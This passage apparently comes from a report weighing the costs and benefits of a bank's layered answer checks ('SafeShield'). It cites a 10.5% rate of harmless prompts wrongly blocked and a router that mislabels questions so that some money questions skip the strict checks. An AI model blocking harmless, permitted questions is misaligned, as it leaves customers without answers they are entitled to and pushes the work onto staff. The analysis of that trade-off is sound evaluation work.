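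Wrongly blocked answers may take up more time than the delay. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, SafeShield's combined checks stopped 10.5% of harmless prompts. If that rate held for 10,000 questions about fees, employees would have to answer 1,050 of them, which at ten minutes each is 175 hours of work. The extra 4.4 seconds per customer would add up to about 12 hours of waiting. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 answers would have been wrong, the strict check catches 40, and ten of those 40 customers would have acted on the error. The check then prevents £30,000 in unexpected charges, which probably justifies the staff time. If only five answers would have been wrong, it prevents about £3,000, which may not justify the time. The check almost certainly isn't worthwhile for questions about opening hours.

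The pipeline depends on the router, which decides which design each question gets. SafeShield's classifier mislabelled about one banking question in six, and a question about charges that it labelled "opening hours" would skip every strict check. The bank can reduce this risk by using the strict path whenever either of the two most likely intents involves money, and by logging both scores. More customers would then wait, including some who only asked about opening hours.
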